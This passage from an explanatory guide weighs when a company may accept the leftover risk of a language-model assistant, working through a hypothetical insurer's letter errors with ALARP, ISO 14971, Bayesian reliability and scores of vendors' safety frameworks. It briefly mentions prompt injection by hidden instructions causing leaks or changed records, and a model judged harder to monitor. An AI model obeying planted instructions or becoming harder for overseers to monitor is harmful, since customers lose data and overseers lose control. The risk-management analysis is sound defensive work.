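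The rules of evidence can also affect what a company chooses to record. In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. Many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. The insurer could therefore keep its new filter out of evidence but might have to hand over the test that found 12 wrong drafts in 400. Protecting repairs more than investigations is a problem for language models, because a deployer usually can't choose a good workaround until it has measured the defect.

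## When is it defensible to accept the remaining risk?

Suppose the insurer has restricted its assistant, installed automatic checks and had clerks read every letter, but 48 of its 10,000 monthly letters still reach customers with a material error. Someone has to decide whether to keep using the assistant.

A risk isn't acceptable just because nobody can remove it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots that go on learning in use, argues that the risk left after all safety measures must also be limited, justified and open to revision. It compares the problem to building a playground. Some children will fall whatever the builder does, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. Companies that use AI agents can expect to decide often whether to accept the remaining risk, since *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*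 (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) warns that significant risk remains even after several controls.

### Four tests of acceptability

In advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. A company can apply this test by imagining David C's worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the assistant has. The insurer might tolerate an attacker who could draft letters, but not one who could pay claims. However, the test doesn't define what is tolerable or account for the risks of the alternative. Fraudsters also deceive clerks, so the insurer might be no safer without the assistant.

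British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law, explains the test in *ALARP "at a glance"*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

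ALARP can require measures that would fail an ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Having clerks read every letter costs the insurer $15,000 a month and saves it $6,400, so it would fail. If the insurer applied ALARP to its letters, it would have to keep the clerks reading them unless a cost of 2.3 times the savings counted as grossly disproportionate.

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows where gross disproportion begins. HSE offers no simple formula, though it accepts a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is larger. It acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider. engineers.scot (2024) calls these judgments potentially "very subjective". The legal basis is also open to challenge because, as SHP Online points out, the 1949 case HSE relies on, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, was a personal-injury claim that predates the current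 safety law.

HSE avoids much of this difficulty by comparing an employer's measures with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, HSE expects employers to follow existing practice as far as it applies, then consider what more they can do.

Medical device makers use a benefit–risk test from ISO 14971, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists among established standards. The manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance. If a risk exceeds them and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can still accept the risk by showing that the medical benefits of the device's intended use outweigh it. The manufacturer's own savings don't count. By analogy, the insurer would have to show that its customers gained something, such as a reply within an hour instead of a week.

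This test is weak because a manufacturer may have to decide before anyone has established the benefit. Penda Health's trial found better clinical notes but could not show that patients were healthier. The test also depends on a clear intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues argue that companies assessing general-purpose AI must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse.

A simpler test is whether the system does less harm than the people or software it replaces. Of the four tests, this one most directly counts the harm that would continue without the new system. The insurer could apply it by running its assistant in shadow mode, as Penda did, and comparing the drafts with its clerks' letters.

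Two systems with the same average error rate can fail in different ways. Clerks tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas one outdated policy file could put the same mistake in a thousand of an AI assistant's letters in a morning. Rare harms also take a long time to compare. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. And a system can pass a comparison with the one it replaces merely because the old one was bad.

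### The insurer's calculation

Suppose the assistant saves the insurer $20,000 a month after the costs of the model, the checks and the clerks. Each wrong letter costs the insurer about $40 in staff time to correct and costs the customer another $160 on average, which makes up the $200 used in earlier examples.

| Cost of the 48 wrong letters | Total per month | Left from the $20,000 saving |
|---|---|---|
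| $40 each (the insurer's costs only) | $1,920 | $18,080 |
| $200 each (including customers' losses) | $9,600 | $10,400 |
| 47 at $40 and one at $100,000 | $101,880 | A loss of $81,880 |

A single very expensive letter is enough to make the assistant not worth using, even though the first two rows clearly favor it. For example, a letter might give the wrong appeal deadline and cause a customer to lose a valid $100,000 claim for a house fire.

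At $40 per ordinary error, the assistant would break even if it sent one such letter every five and a half months, or one in every 265 wrong letters. The insurer would need almost 17 months without such a letter to be 95% confident that they were less frequent than that. By then, the vendor would probably have replaced the model more than once.

Suppose the insurer guesses that a $100,000 error will happen once in ten years. That adds only $833 a month to the average cost, so the calculation still favours the assistant. But the guess could easily be wrong, and the average doesn't show that one family would bear the whole loss.

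The insurer therefore needs to cap the cost of any single error as well as keep the average acceptable. It could have clerks write every letter in which an error might cost more than $5,000, and use ordinary software to enforce the rule. Even if three errors a month then cost the full $5,000, the month's 48 errors would cost $16,800 in total, which is still less than the saving.

A cap on each letter doesn't limit the total damage when many letters contain the same mistake. A thousand such letters would cost $200,000 at the average rate. The insurer could send letters in batches of 100 and check a sample from each before releasing the next, though a small sample would reveal only a common error.

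HSE also treats large accidents separately. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of one death a century, which would sound minor if only the average mattered.

Some systems have no obvious cap on the losses they can cause. If an agent can run any command on a company's network, nobody can reliably estimate the worst loss, and multiplying a guess by a small probability gives a meaningless result. The company should then restrict what the agent can do so that the worst loss can be estimated, or not use the agent.

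### People who did not choose the system

The insurer receives the $20,000 saving, while its customers, who had no say in whether the insurer used the assistant, bear $160 of the average $200 loss. A system can pass a test based on everyone's total gains and losses even if it makes some people much worse off.

HSE describes three kinds of criteria that regulators use for such decisions:

- **Equity:** everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits to others.
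- **Utility:** the cost of a safety measure must be in reasonable proportion to its benefit.
- **Technology:** companies must use the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

HSE says that equity-based limits can lead to expensive decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and that utility-based criteria set no upper limit on risk. It also says that a rule based on the best technology could make furniture factories install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean.

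HSE's framework combines them by ruling out very high risks almost regardless of their benefits and applying the ALARP test to lower ones. As a guideline, it sets the limit on the annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE says that these limits rarely decide a case in practice, partly because most industries keep risks well below them. HSE still relies on the framework but does not offer it as guidance for employers.

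The insurer could adopt a similar rule that no more than 1% of any type of letter may reach customers with a material error. Its overall error rate of 0.48% is well below that limit. But about six of the 300 letters refusing a claim (1.9%) would still contain an error after the automatic checks and the clerks' review. That exceeds the limit, and the customers who receive these letters may have the most to lose, so clerks should write them instead of the assistant.

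The insurer should choose these groups before it sees the results. With enough small groups, some will exceed 1% by chance, and if the insurer picks the groups afterwards, it can hide a real problem.

The insurer could also take on some of the harm by honouring any letter that promises a customer too much. It would then bear the $250 loss from a wrong deductible, which would give it a stronger reason to prevent the error. This wouldn't help a customer who believed a wrong refusal and never complained.

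### Who should sign, and for how long?

The person who accepts the risk needs the authority to stop the system and should be answerable for the losses. R. Doyle, who owns the deductible entry in the insurer's register, can withdraw only one type of letter, so probably shouldn't accept the risk of the whole assistant. The head of claims could accept it instead. Since the saving benefits that manager's budget, the head of complaints should review the decision first and be able to refer it to the chief executive.

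David C adds that the people who own the risk must understand that no product will remove prompt injection completely. The document they sign should therefore describe the worst case in plain words, next to the measured error rates and the cap. It should also list the safety measures the insurer rejected and what each would have cost, so a later reader can judge whether the cost was disproportionate.

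An acceptance should expire because the evidence for it covers only a limited amount of use. Suppose an audit of 300 letters finds no errors, and the insurer began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. The chance that the next *m* letters will also be free of errors is then

301/(301 + *m*).

The probability of no failure is 75% for the next 100 letters but only 23% for the next 1,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reaches a similar result with more cautious assumptions. As the period of future use grows, the confidence that nothing will fail shrinks towards the probability that the software has no faults, which is zero for a model with a known defect.

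It would be reasonable for the insurer to accept the risk for at most six months, and for that acceptance to end earlier if the model, its instructions or its tools change. If nobody renews the acceptance, the assistant should stop drafting. Renewal requires new measurements and another look at safeguards that were once too expensive, because prices fall and better tools appear. Without these checks, renewal can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

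The insurer should also decide in advance which events will end its acceptance of the risk early, because people who have defended a system for months may otherwise find reasons to keep it. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Measured event | What the insurer stops |
|---|---|
| An audit of 400 sent letters finds six or more material errors | All drafting, until it finds the cause |
| One error costs a customer more than $5,000 | That type of letter |
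| A hidden instruction leads to a leak or a changed record | The assistant's access to the tool involved |
| Clerks catch fewer than 30 of 100 planted errors | Letters whose acceptance depends on human review |

At the current error rate, an audit of 400 letters would find about two errors on average. Monthly audits would find six or more, enough to raise the alarm, by chance about once in six years. A single audit would raise the alarm 78% of the time if the true error rate quadrupled, but only 19% of the time if it doubled, so an insurer that considers a doubling unacceptable needs a larger sample.

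The insurer can follow these rules only if it keeps enough trained clerks to take over at short notice, and their wages are part of the assistant's cost.

### How acceptance decays

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The seals were not designed to erode, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, and a seal failed.

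In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to language models in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies are gradually coming to rely on model output they should treat as untrusted, especially in agents, and that they mistake the absence of successful attacks for security. Willison shares the concern in a piece of the same title and wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection before an attack causes serious economic harm.

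SQL injection, an older attack on website databases, is a precedent. According to David C, it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better practices became standard only after a decade of break-ins.

The same thing could happen at the insurer through a series of small changes. Clerks who rarely find an error might cut their reading from three minutes to one. A manager might raise the limit for automatic payments from $1,000 to $2,000, and then to $5,000. Each step would look reasonable because nothing went wrong after the previous one, but a year later the insurer could be running a system whose risks nobody has formally accepted.

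Uneventful use is evidence of safety, and an organisation that ignored it could never learn that a precaution was unnecessary. Statisticians formalise this with Bayesian inference, updating an initial estimate as results arrive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to driverless cars.

A period without incidents is stronger evidence of safety if the system faced the danger often. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that its assistant is vulnerable to a certain attack, and that any attempt on a vulnerable assistant would succeed and be noticed. If attackers try in 5% of months, a year without incident lowers the estimate only to 35%. If they try in half of all months, it falls to about 0.02%. The insurer usually doesn't know how often attackers try, so it can learn more from deliberate attacks by its own testers. The difficulties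 that lead to hallucination, however, come up every day, so thousands of carefully checked letters are strong evidence of how often the assistant hallucinates.

Long periods without failure can mislead people who treat each use as an independent test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that assumption. In its examples, cautious confidence in the system rises with each success, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. One interpretation is that a very long run of successes may mean the tests were too alike. For example, a thousand shuttle flights in warm weather would have revealed little about how the shuttle would perform on a cold morning.

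*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds an exception for systems simple enough to be free of faults, such as some that shut down nuclear reactors, where more successes cannot undermine confidence. This exception doesn't cover a language model with a known defect.

The eroded seals on Challenger's earlier flights were warnings. The insurer should therefore record near misses, such as a case where a hidden instruction fooled the assistant but ordinary software blocked the payment. If it can't tell what caused an incident, it could follow *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), which calculates the confidence for each possible combination of failures and uses the lowest result.

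### How much risk do vendors accept?

A written limit makes this kind of drift easier to notice, because people can see when someone changes the limit. The companies that build the most capable models have published safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, but few of these define how much risk is acceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The highest scores for defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, were 22% for Meta and 16% for OpenAI.

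None of the frameworks included a risk tolerance that combined the severity of an outcome with its probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. None included a measurable target for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The companies did better on procedure, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

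Some commitments also weakened. In 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic later removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, though it published detailed reasons. Several frameworks let a company consider how much risk it adds to what competitors already create. If every company does this, each can cite the others' lower standards to justify lowering its own.

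These scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The scoring also involved judgment, and the criteria came largely from a framework by researchers at SaferAI, which carried out the review. Even so, a deployer can't find out from most of these documents how much risk its vendor has accepted. The documents deal with catastrophes, so the insurer would have to set its own limit for wrong letters anyway.

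### Applying the tests to the four deployments

| Deployment | Was the worst case limited? | Had the operator taken reasonable further measures? | Was it better than the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's chatbot | No. A disclaimer did not prevent illegal advice | No. The bot stayed online for about two years | The city published no comparison |
| Nabla's medical transcripts | Partly. Clinicians had to approve each note | No. Nabla erased the recordings | Nobody outside could check |
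| Penda's AI Consult | Partly. Clinicians could reject the advice | Yes. Penda coached staff and made the tool faster | Fewer errors in notes, but no proven benefit to health |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Uncertain, because it was harder to monitor | Some. OpenAI extended its monitoring | Better in most tests, some of them less trustworthy |

Penda has the strongest case for accepting the remaining risk, because it compared results with and without the tool and its clinicians often have no specialist to consult. But its trial could not rule out rare serious harm, so whether it continues to accept the risk should depend on further results.

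New York has the weakest case for accepting the remaining risk. Wrong answers could harm even workers and tenants who had never used the bot, because an employer or landlord might act on those answers. The city could have prevented the illegal advice cheaply by replacing the bot's answers on tips, rent and wages with links to the official rules.

Nabla's use of an imperfect transcription model could have been defensible, because doctors make mistakes in their notes too. Erasing the recordings is harder to justify. Keeping them creates a privacy risk, but Nabla could have stored them securely for a few months, with patients' consent, so that people could check disputed passages against them. The burden would hardly have been grossly disproportionate for a tool used in millions of visits.

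Astra is the hardest case to judge. A customer that gives it a narrow task and few tools can limit the worst harm it could do in that use, and may be safer with Astra than with the model Astra replaced. But OpenAI's decision to release it also affected people who never chose to use it. OpenAI has not specified how weak its monitoring would have to become before it held back further scaling, so outsiders cannot tell which measurement would lead it to do so.
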